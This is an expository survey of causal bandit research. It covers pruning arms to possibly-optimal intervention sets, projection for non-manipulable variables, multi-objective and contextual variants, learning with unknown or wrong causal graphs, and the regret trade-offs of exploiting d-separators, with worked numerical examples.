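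The territory starts with Y. Z joins because it shares a hidden cause with Y, then X joins as a descendant of Z, and W joins because it shares a hidden cause with X. The remaining variables, S and T, both have arrows into the territory, so {S, T} is the border and a possibly-optimal set.

To find the others, suppose the learner sets some variable, delete all arrows into it, including double-headed ones, and repeat the procedure.

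| Variable set first | Territory | Border |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y, Z, X, W | S, T |
| W | Y, Z, X | T, W |
| X | Y | T, W, X |
| Z | Y | T, W, X |

For example, if the learner sets X, then Z can no longer influence Y, so step 1 removes Z from the graph even though it shares a hidden cause with Y. The territory is then Y alone, and the border is Y's three parents.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that every border found in this way is possibly optimal, and that a set is possibly optimal exactly when the procedure, applied after intervening on that set, returns the same set as the border. Their algorithm finds the only three such sets in this graph by examining the four cases in the table instead of all 32 subsets. With binary variables, the three sets provide 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 arms, compared with 75 for all minimal sets and 243 for all subsets. As *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*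 (2025) notes, no intervention on any other set can beat the best of these arms.

### How much regret pruning saves

Lee and Bareinboim tested four ways of choosing the arms, each combined with standard bandit algorithms, on three simulated systems. The table gives the number of arms and the cumulative regret averaged over 300 runs.

| Arms the learner considers | Four variables, no hidden common causes | The chain with a hidden cause of X and Y | The graph with S, T, W, X and Z |
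|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly-optimal sets | 4 arms, regret 3.0 | 4 arms, regret 16.1 | 16 arms, regret 91.4 |
| Minimal sets | 49 arms, regret 48.0 | 5 arms, regret 21.4 | 75 arms, regret 472.4 |
| Every subset | 81 arms, regret 72 | 9 arms, regret 42.9 | 243 arms, regret 1,469.0 |
| All variables at once | 16 arms, regret 12 | 4 arms, regret 272.1 | 32 arms, regret 2,784.8 |

The first column shows kl-UCB after 1,000 rounds, the second Thompson sampling after 1,000 rounds, and the third Thompson sampling after 10,000.

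In the system without hidden common causes, setting all the variables at once works fairly well because it includes setting the reward's parents to their best values. It even beats the learner that considers all minimal sets, which has three times as many arms.

In the third system, the best arms set S to 0 and do not intervene on W, X or Z. The hidden influences then cancel, and the reward is 1 about 80% of the time. A learner that sets all five variables can't get above 54%, so it loses at least 0.26 in expected reward per round and never finds a best arm. The learner that considers every subset finds one, but its regret is 16 times that of the learner with the pruned list. It also has roughly 16 times as many arms, leaving out one best arm from each learner's list.

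The mechanisms in the second and third systems are all exclusive-ors, which make hidden causes matter as much as possible. These tests therefore show that intervening on every variable can fail badly, but not how often it would fail in real systems. The benefit of having fewer arms doesn't depend on the exclusive-ors, and it appears in the first system too.

### Variables that nobody can set

Often the learner can observe a variable but not set it. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an example in which diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects heart failure, and diet and heart failure share a hidden cause. If the learner could set both diet and cholesterol, the only choices that could be optimal would be to set cholesterol or do nothing. Changing the diet would be pointless, because setting cholesterol could achieve at least as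 much.

But nobody can set cholesterol directly. Crossing it off the list would leave only doing nothing, which is wrong, since a change of diet may now be the best option. The list has to be worked out again from a graph without cholesterol. Lee and Bareinboim build this graph by projection:

- Draw an arrow from one remaining variable to another if a directed path connects them and passes only through removed variables.
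- Draw a double-headed arrow between two remaining variables if a common cause reaches both of them through removed variables only. Keep the existing double-headed arrows between remaining variables.

The usual procedure, applied to the projected graph, provably finds exactly the right sets. In the example's projected graph, diet has an arrow directly into heart failure and still shares a hidden cause with it, so the learner should consider both changing the diet and doing nothing.

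Projection also matters when every common cause is recorded. In the clinic where age influenced both the physicians' choice of drug and recovery, the reward's parents are the drug and age. Nobody can set a patient's age, so projection removes it and puts a double-headed arrow between drug and recovery. Letting the physicians choose is then possibly optimal, because physicians who matched drugs to age well could achieve better results than giving everyone the same drug, although letting them choose was a poor option in that clinic.

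Bareinboim and colleagues simulated a system with five variables besides the reward, three of which the learner could set. Of the 27 possible arms, 19 came from minimal sets and 15 from possibly-optimal ones. After 10,000 rounds of an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, the average regret over 2,000 runs was 656 with all 27 arms, 467 with the 19 and 359 with the 15. Regret was about 24 per arm in each case, so the gain here came from having fewer arms to explore. Sharing data between the 15 arms reduced the regret further, to 281.

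Pruning doesn't always help. In Lee and Bareinboim's simulation of the diet graph, the learner had only three arms, all of them possibly optimal, so there was nothing to remove.

### Policies that respond to what the learner sees

A learner that responds to context has to choose which variables to observe as well as which to intervene on. *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) studies these two choices together. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary contextual bandit does badly.

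In the example, the learner sees a context C and can set X₁ and X₂. Without intervention, X₁ equals C in 80% of rounds. A hidden fair coin U affects both X₂ and the reward, and X₂ equals U whenever X₁ equals C. The reward is 1 if C is 1 or if X₂ equals U, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Set both X₁ and X₂ in response to C | 0.75 |
| Do nothing | 0.90 |
| Set only X₁, always equal to C | 1.00 |

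The contextual bandit sets X₂ without knowing U, so X₂ matches U only half the time. Setting only X₁ lets the system match X₂ to U itself. Of the 15 ways to choose which variables to set and what each should respond to, only two are worth considering here: setting X₁ in response to C, or setting X₂ in response to C. The others are redundant or can never do better than one of these two.

These methods assume that the learner can set several variables at once. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that can set only one, choosing its value based on everything that influences it. For example, a doctor has three weeks to improve a patient's kidney function but can prescribe medication for only one of those weeks. The doctor can treat weight, blood pressure or blood flow to the kidneys, using all the measurements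 taken so far to decide.

Simoes and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. If the doctor could set all of the reward's parents at once, they would be the only set of variables to consider. When the doctor can set only one variable at a time, more candidates remain. A variable W can be dropped only if a single other variable X lies on every directed path from W to the reward. A policy for X can then match any policy for W by setting X to the value it would have taken under that policy.

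Suppose a hospital's budget affects its staffing, staffing affects both waiting times and medical errors, and those two affect recovery. Staffing lies on every path from the budget to recovery, so the hospital can ignore the budget. But neither waiting times nor errors lies on every path from staffing to recovery, so staffing, waiting times and errors all remain candidates for intervention. If recovery requires both short waits and few errors, better staffing might achieve both, while improving only one might not help.

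This argument holds only if policies can respond to observations. Fixing X at one value might be worse than fixing W at one value, because X would no longer adapt to its other causes. Simoes and colleagues' algorithm finds the smallest safe list of variables in time proportional to the size of the graph. Adding it to a standard bandit algorithm sped up learning in their simulations, although their regret measure counts only the choice of variable, not the choice of value.

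### Several objectives at once

When a learner has several rewards, there may be no single best arm. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) looks for Pareto-optimal arms, meaning arms for which no other arm is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It corrects an earlier method by Bhatija and colleagues, which built one territory around all the rewards together.

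The shared territory can be too large. In one graph, a hidden cause links the variable X₁ to the first reward. Another variable, X₃, descends from X₁ but affects only the second reward, which shares no hidden cause with its ancestors. The earlier method still includes X₃ in the territory and lists doing nothing as possibly optimal. But setting X₃ to its best value leaves the first reward unchanged and can't make the second worse, so doing nothing shouldn't be listed.

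Elahi and colleagues instead treat each reward's hidden causes separately. They find each reward's ancestors that share a hidden cause with that reward, remove them by projection, and repeat until none are left. The parents of the rewards in the final graph form one possibly Pareto-optimal set, and repeating the procedure after setting other variables gives the rest. If all variables are binary, the correction removes one of the seven arms in this graph. In a larger graph from their experiments, it reduces the number of arms from 17 to 12. Regret was consistently lower with the shorter lists.

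An arm can also be worse than a random mixture of other arms, even if no single arm beats it. Suppose a clinic wants to cure patients and avoid paying for a drug.

| Policy | Patients cured | Patients who don't need paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug to everyone | 50% | 0% |
| Give it to nobody | 0% | 100% |
| Leave physicians to choose | 25% | 25% |
| Give it to a random two thirds | 33% | 33% |

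The mixture beats the physicians' choices on both objectives, but comparing single arms would never rule those choices out. Elahi and colleagues' algorithm drops an arm once its confidence bounds show that some mixture is better on every objective. In 50 runs of 25,000 rounds each with these numbers, it always eliminated the physicians' choices, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared only single arms never eliminated them. Counting a loss of 1/12 for each round that left the choice to physicians, the regret was 359 for the algorithm and 694 for the single-arm version.

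Mixtures are also necessary when one objective is a constraint. If one arm gives rewards of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and the second reward must average at least 0.5, the best policy plays each arm half the time. For such problems with k arms, Elahi and colleagues prove a bound of order √(kT log T) on both lost reward and constraint violations.

### What happens if the graph is wrong

The learner never tries the arms it has pruned, so it can't discover from its own results that it should have kept one. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) points out that missing a single possibly-optimal set can lead to linear regret, because some model that fits the true graph makes that set the best. (It also studies how to find these sets without knowing the graph.)

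In the drug cabinet example, one missing arrow is enough to cause this. If the learner's graph omits the double-headed arrow between drug and recovery, the procedure returns only {X}. The learner then chooses the drug itself and cures only half the patients, however long it runs, although correcting the labels would cure them all. Omitting the arrow from the labels to the drug has the same result, because the labels then appear irrelevant.

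Extra arrows are much less dangerous. The true system still fits a graph with too many arrows, so the pruned list is longer but still contains an optimal arm. A cautious learner could assume that the reward shares a hidden cause with each of its ancestors. Every minimal set would then be possibly optimal, so the learner could discard only redundant arms. In the graph with S, T, W, X and Z, that would leave 75 arms instead of 16. In Lee and Bareinboim's simulation, those 75 arms led to a regret of 472 instead of 91, still far below the 2,785 from setting every variable.

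## Playing when the causal graph is unknown or wrong

A learner needs the causal graph to prune its arms. If nobody supplies the graph, the learner could spend its first rounds discovering it and then use what it found to choose arms. But it loses reward during those first rounds, and many arrows in a large graph don't affect which arm is best, so it has to decide how much of the graph is worth discovering.

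### Searching a tree for the reward's parent

*Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) studies a learner that sets one of n variables to one of K values in each round, which gives nK arms. Only one variable, the reward's parent, affects the reward directly, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. There are no hidden common causes, and in the simplest version the graph is a tree in which every variable has at most one parent. The learner knows from observational data which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrows point.

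If the expected reward changes when the learner tries each value of a variable X, then X is either the reward's parent or one of that parent's ancestors. If a neighbour of X changes, the arrow runs from X to that neighbour. At most one neighbour can be a cause of X, so the same trials also show the direction of every arrow further down the tree.

The learner starts with a variable near the middle, chosen so that no branch around it contains more than half of the candidates. If this variable doesn't affect the reward, the learner drops it and everything below it. If it does, the learner keeps only that variable and what lies below it, and tests its children to find which branch to follow. The number of search steps grows like log n, whereas going up a long chain one variable at a time could take n steps. Once the learner has found the reward's parent, it runs an upper-confidence-bound (UCB)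 algorithm on that variable's K values.

If d is the largest number of neighbours of any variable, and ε is the smallest effect the learner needs to detect, the cumulative regret against the best single arm is at most of order

K d (log n)² / ε² + √(KT),

up to other logarithmic factors. Ordinary UCB has a bound of order √(nKT). The search is expensive, though. For 1,000 binary variables with at most three neighbours each, effects of at least 0.2 and 95% confidence, the theorem allows about a million rounds for it. Ignoring constants and logarithms in the ordinary bound, the guarantee for discovery is better only after about 550 million rounds.

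Lu and colleagues also prove that the minimum effect sizes are necessary. If one variable's effect on another, or an ancestor's effect on the reward, can be arbitrarily small, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(nKT), so discovery can't improve on the ordinary rate. For example, suppose no arrows connect the variables, each variable equals 1 unless the learner changes it, and one setting of one variable raises the reward slightly. Trials of other arms then provide no evidence about that setting, so the learner has to check the arms one by one.

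The method extends to some graphs with more connections, where the search ends with a small group of variables instead of one. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) presents a learner that also looks for the reward's parents first but doesn't need to know which variables are neighbours. Both learners leave much of the graph undiscovered.

### Which hidden causes to look for

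When there are hidden common causes, finding the reward's parents is not enough to identify the best intervention, which may be on a more distant ancestor. In *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu work out what the learner must discover to find every possibly optimal intervention set.

The learner needs the arrows among the reward and its ancestors, but only some of the hidden causes. One example graph has three variables besides the reward and five possibly-optimal sets. If the learner overlooks the hidden cause that V₂ shares with the reward, it finds only three of the sets. If it overlooks the one that V₁ and V₂ share, it finds four. It still finds all five if it overlooks the one that V₁ and V₃ share.

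The learner must always check whether the reward shares a hidden cause with each of its ancestors, because missing one loses at least one possibly-optimal set. Pairs of ancestors need checking only if a hidden cause they share could enlarge the territory, the part of the graph where hidden causes influence the reward. With ten ancestors, the learner must test between 10 and 55 pairs.

In each test, the learner holds the other parents of two variables fixed. It then compares how the second variable behaves when the first happens to take a value with how it behaves when the learner sets the first to that value. In the clinic with no record of age, 15% of patients recovered when physicians chose drug A, but 40% recovered when a trial assigned it, a difference that reveals a hidden common cause.

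To find the arrows, the learner repeatedly fixes a random set of variables and tests which of the rest still affect each other. If X affects Y both directly and through M, fixing M blocks the indirect route, so any remaining effect is direct. The number of rounds needed for discovery grows only polynomially with the number of variables, again assuming that no effect is too small. The learner then runs UCB on the arms it has kept, although in the worst case their number still grows exponentially.

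In simulations on sets of 50 random graphs, testing only the necessary pairs took fewer trials than finding every hidden cause, though the difference shrank as hidden causes became more common. Both methods needed many trials, with runs lasting on the order of 100 million rounds. With 20 binary variables, there are about 3.5 billion possible interventions, too many to try once each in that time. But with ten variables there are only 59,049, so an ordinary algorithm could try each about 1,700 times. The regret comparison doesn't include such an algorithm. The stated settings also use a permitted error probability δ of 0.99, at which the theorem guarantees nothing, so a reliable search would need more trials.

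### A reward that hides its own causes

In *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) argue that a learner may do better without looking for the reward's parents. They assume no hidden variables and that the learner can set up to m variables at once.

The main example works like a panel of 20 switches that are all off by default. Turning on switches 1 and 2 together turns on all the others. The average reward is 1 if two particular switches are on and 0 otherwise. The learner can set two switches per round but doesn't know which two determine the reward.

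Turning on switches 1 and 2 always earns the full reward, because the right pair is then on, whichever it is. For the same reason, the learner can't tell from the result which pair matters. It can find out only by turning on other pairs, and each of those trials earns nothing if switches 1 and 2 are the right pair.

The proof compares the case where switches 1 and 2 matter with the case where some other pair does. The two cases differ only when the learner turns on that other pair. If the reward noise is normally distributed with variance 1, keeping the error probability at or below δ requires at least 2 log(1/(4δ)) trials of that pair on average. For δ = 1%, this is 6.4 trials for each of the 189 other pairs. A learner that must identify the right pair therefore loses about 1,200 in reward if that pair is switches 1 and 2, while one that keeps those switches on loses nothing.

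If the probability of misidentifying the parents falls as fast as exp(−T^a), regret on these problems grows at least as fast as T^a. An algorithm that tests all pairs equally often makes this probability fall exponentially, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

This trade-off is milder than the paper's title suggests. An error probability of 1/T requires only on the order of log T trials of each pair, and even exp(−√T) is compatible with regret of order √T. The two aims conflict at the level of rates only if the error probability must shrink even faster.

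Shahverdikondori and colleagues also call their construction "intentionally degenerate". If each switch sometimes failed to come on, a learner that kept trying to turn on switches 1 and 2 would see which failures affected the reward. Given enough rounds, it would learn the parents without having to try other actions.

### Sampling arms without looking for parents

A stronger argument against discovery is that the learner may lose little by skipping it. Suppose there are n = 20 binary variables, the reward has k = 2 parents, and the learner can set m = 4 variables at once. If there are no hidden variables, some intervention on exactly four variables is always optimal, so the learner can ignore interventions on fewer variables. There are 4,845 sets of four variables and 2⁴ ways to set each, which leaves 2⁴ × 4,845 = 77,520 arms.

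Any arm that sets both parents to their best values is optimal, whatever it does with the other two variables. There are at least 612 such arms, or one in 127. The algorithm relies on the fact that a few hundred arms drawn at random will almost certainly include one.

1. Divide log √T by the share of optimal arms, and draw that many arms at random. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 583.
2. Run UCB on those arms and ignore the rest.

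The chance of missing every optimal arm is at most 1/√T, or 1% here. The learner may settle on an excellent arm without identifying which two of its four settings matter.

For variables with ℓ values each and m at least as large as k, Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order

√(T × max{(ℓ − 1)^k C(n, k) / C(m, k), ℓ^k}),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n variables. For the example, the factor multiplying T is 190/6, or about 32, compared with 77,520 for separate arms. The proof imagines that every variable has a default value and that one pair of non-default values raises the reward. There are 190 possible pairs of variables, and a trial that changes four variables tests six of them. The problem is therefore about as hard as an ordinary bandit with 32 arms.

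The algorithm's upper bound has ℓ^k where the lower bound has (ℓ − 1)^k, which gives a factor of 127. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is about 11,300 under the upper bound, 5,600 under the lower bound, and 278,000 for an algorithm that treats all arms as separate. The two bounds are close when variables have many values or the reward has few parents. For binary variables and ten parents, they differ by a factor of 32.

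The lower bound holds even if the learner knows every arrow among the variables other than the reward, so in the worst case only knowing the arrows into the reward helps. If the learner knew the reward's two parents, it would have only four arms to compare. It can do almost as well without knowing them if it can set all 20 variables at once, because a quarter of all arms are then optimal. If it can't set all the parents at once, it may have to explore every intervention on m variables. With one parent and one intervention at a time, the factor is n(ℓ − 1), which is nearly the nK in Lu and colleagues' lower bound.

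The algorithm has to know k, which determines how many arms it draws. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match its performance for every k without knowing k. Their alternative starts with a short phase that uses many random arms, then halves the number of new arms and doubles the length with each phase. It also carries forward an extra arm from each phase that repeats a random choice made in that phase, so the learner can return to what worked before. When the learner can set every variable and the reward has three binary parents, not knowing k doubles the regret bound.

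### How large is the gain in practice?

The experiments used eight three-valued variables, one reward parent and 10,000 rounds, and averaged results over 100 runs. Both algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of RAPS, the method of Konobeev and colleagues that finds the parents first, and of UCB on all the arms.

Several features of the test contribute to this large gain. When the learner could set six variables at once, there were at least 20,412 arms, so UCB couldn't try every arm even once. The new algorithm needs only about 18, according to the formula. RAPS searches by setting one variable at a time, although the learner could set three or six. A single parent favours RAPS, as Shahverdikondori and colleagues point out, but no comparison includes a discovery method that uses larger interventions.

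Shahverdikondori and colleagues also changed their own algorithms for the tests. Whenever the variables took the values that another arm would have set, the learner counted the result as a trial of that arm too. This treats observing a value as equivalent to setting it, which can be wrong when there are observed common causes. They acknowledge that the change may cause high regret in some problems, although it helped on average in their random ones. The factor of 20 therefore includes the benefits of both skipping discovery and sharing data between arms.

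Skipping discovery is also unsafe when there are hidden common causes. The algorithm plays only arms that set as many variables as the learner can, but in the drug cabinet example, every arm that sets both variables is worse than the best arm.

### When a measurement separates the action from the reward

A learner may also have a graph that might be wrong. Suppose a clinic measures a blood marker after giving each drug, and its graph shows the drugs affecting recovery only through the marker. If the graph is right, patients with the same marker level have the same chance of recovery whichever drug they took, so the clinic can pool results from all the drugs by marker level.

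In *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022) call a problem conditionally benign if the reward, given the value of such a variable Z, has the same distribution under every arm. This holds whenever Z d-separates the action from the reward. It also holds in the front-door example, where age affects both physicians' choices and recovery, as long as the learner always decides who gets the drug. The property can fail if one of the arms lets physicians choose, because their choices carry information about age.

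C-UCB, an algorithm introduced in 2020, relies on this property. It calculates an upper confidence bound for each value of Z from all the rounds in which that value occurred. It then averages these bounds for each arm, weighting them by how often the arm produces each value, and plays the arm with the highest average. The learner has to know those frequencies in advance. If Z has |Z| values and there are |A| arms, the regret against the best arm is of order √(|Z|T) instead of √(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 drugs and four marker levels, this is a fifth of the ordinary bound.

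Now suppose that the graph is wrong, and drug B also helps patients in a way that the marker doesn't show.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| High marker | 60% of patients, of whom 60% recover | 40% of patients, of whom 80% recover |
| Low marker | 40% of patients, of whom 20% recover | 60% of patients, of whom 40% recover |
| All | 44% recover | 56% recover |

Patients with a high marker recover more often on both drugs, and drug A produces a high marker more often, so C-UCB favors A. Once most of its results come from A, it estimates recovery at 60% for a high marker and 20% for a low one. It therefore predicts that B would cure 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36% of patients. Early patients may have done well on B, but the algorithm grouped their results by marker level, not by drug. It loses an average of 0.12 cures per patient indefinitely, or 1,200 over 10,000 patients.

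Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any number of arms and any number of values of Z, there is a problem in which C-UCB loses at least 1/120 per round in the long run, even if it has the correct frequencies.

### Testing the assumption during play

Their own algorithm, HAC-UCB, trusts the separating variable until the results contradict it.

1. Play every arm several times, and compare how often it produces each value of Z with the frequencies supplied in advance. If they differ too much, use the observed frequencies.
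2. Play every arm a few more times.
3. Before each later round, compare each arm's own confidence bound with the one that C-UCB calculates for it. If they are close enough for all arms, follow C-UCB.
4. If they ever differ too much, switch to ordinary UCB for good.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, HAC-UCB's regret is of order √(|Z|T), like C-UCB's, when Z separates the action from the reward, and at most of order T^(3/4) √(|A||Z|) when it doesn't. In simulations of the first case, the regret of HAC-UCB and C-UCB was almost identical and did not increase with the number of arms. In a case designed to mislead C-UCB, HAC-UCB switched successfully but still did worse than ordinary UCB.

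The test can be slow to detect an error. In the two-drug example, patients on B do 20 percentage points better than C-UCB predicts. With the published thresholds, the test would typically detect this only if the planned number of patients were at least about eight million. Most of the delay comes from an allowance for errors in the supplied frequencies. Without that allowance, about 20,000 patients would be enough.

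Some delay is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an algorithm with regret of order √(|A|T) on every problem can't achieve a better rate on all the conditionally benign ones. The learner has to play an arm to find out whether it has an effect that Z misses, and the causal assumption was supposed to save those plays. A learner whose records may be biased faces the same difficulty.

Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits: The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity*, quantify the trade-off between regret on conditionally benign problems and regret in general. Let R₁ be an algorithm's worst regret on conditionally benign problems and R₂ its worst regret on any problem. Unless R₂ grows in proportion to T, the product R₁R₂ must be at least of order |A|T. With 100 arms, four values of Z and a million rounds, ordinary UCB has a regret of about 10,000 in both cases, ignoring constants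 and logarithms. An algorithm that reduces R₁ to 2,000, a fifth of UCB's regret, must have an R₂ of at least 50,000, so its regret can be five times UCB's if the problem is not conditionally benign.

They also show that a method called dynamic balancing achieves this. It runs C-UCB and UCB side by side, each with a stated limit on its regret. In each round it follows the algorithm whose limit is lower for the number of rounds that algorithm has played so far. It drops an algorithm if its average reward falls too far behind to be consistent with its limit. For the same numbers, HAC-UCB's guarantee for R₂ is about 630,000, so dynamic balancing is clearly better in the worst case.

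The learner might instead try to find a separating variable from data. De Kroon, Mooij and Belgrave (2020), in *Causal Bandits without prior knowledge using separating sets*, run causal discovery algorithms on the results as they come in. In their simulations, this clearly beat ordinary bandit algorithms when the discovery algorithms worked reasonably well. But their regret bound assumes the separating variables are correct, and even then it only matches UCB's.

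### Learning the frequencies as well

C-UCB must be given how often each arm produces each value of Z. Liu and colleagues prove that without any of this information, no algorithm can improve on the ordinary worst-case rate, even if Z separates the action from the reward. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* shows that a learner can still use fewer trials on many individual problems.

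In its example, a learner chooses among doctors with different prescribing habits. In each round, the learner picks a doctor, then sees which treatment the doctor prescribes and how the patient does. The doctors affect patients only through the treatments. The learner stops once it can name the best doctor with an error probability of at most δ, and aims to use as few rounds as possible.

How much pooling saves depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose two treatments cure 60% and 40% of patients, and a doctor prescribes each of them half the time. The variance of a single outcome is 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from chance within each treatment and only 0.01 from the doctor's choice of treatment. With many doctors, pooling their data gives precise estimates of the cure rates, so only the 0.01 remains, and the learner needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients per doctor. If one treatment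 cured everybody and the other nobody, all the variance would come from the doctor's choices, and pooling would save nothing. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, which concerns the worst case.

The algorithm calculates what share of rounds each doctor should get to rule out, as quickly as possible, every similar problem in which another doctor is best. It chooses doctors to match those shares, updates the shares as results come in, and stops when the evidence against all such problems exceeds a threshold. As δ approaches zero, the number of rounds matches a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, if the learner can calculate the shares exactly. Calculating them is a convex problem with two treatments but can be hard with more, so the paper offers an approximation. In experiments, the method needed fewer rounds than algorithms that ignored the treatments.

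Earlier methods set separate thresholds for the frequencies and the rewards, which doubled the number of rounds required for very small δ. The new threshold covers both and removes this factor of two. The gain is much smaller at ordinary error levels. With ten doctors, two treatments, 1,000 patients per doctor and δ = 0.1%, the new threshold is less than 10% lower, because most of it doesn't depend on δ.

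The method doesn't test whether the treatments account for everything the doctors do. In the two-drug example, with the drugs in place of doctors and the marker in place of treatments, it would wrongly estimate that drug A is better. More data would reduce the estimate's stated uncertainty without correcting the error.
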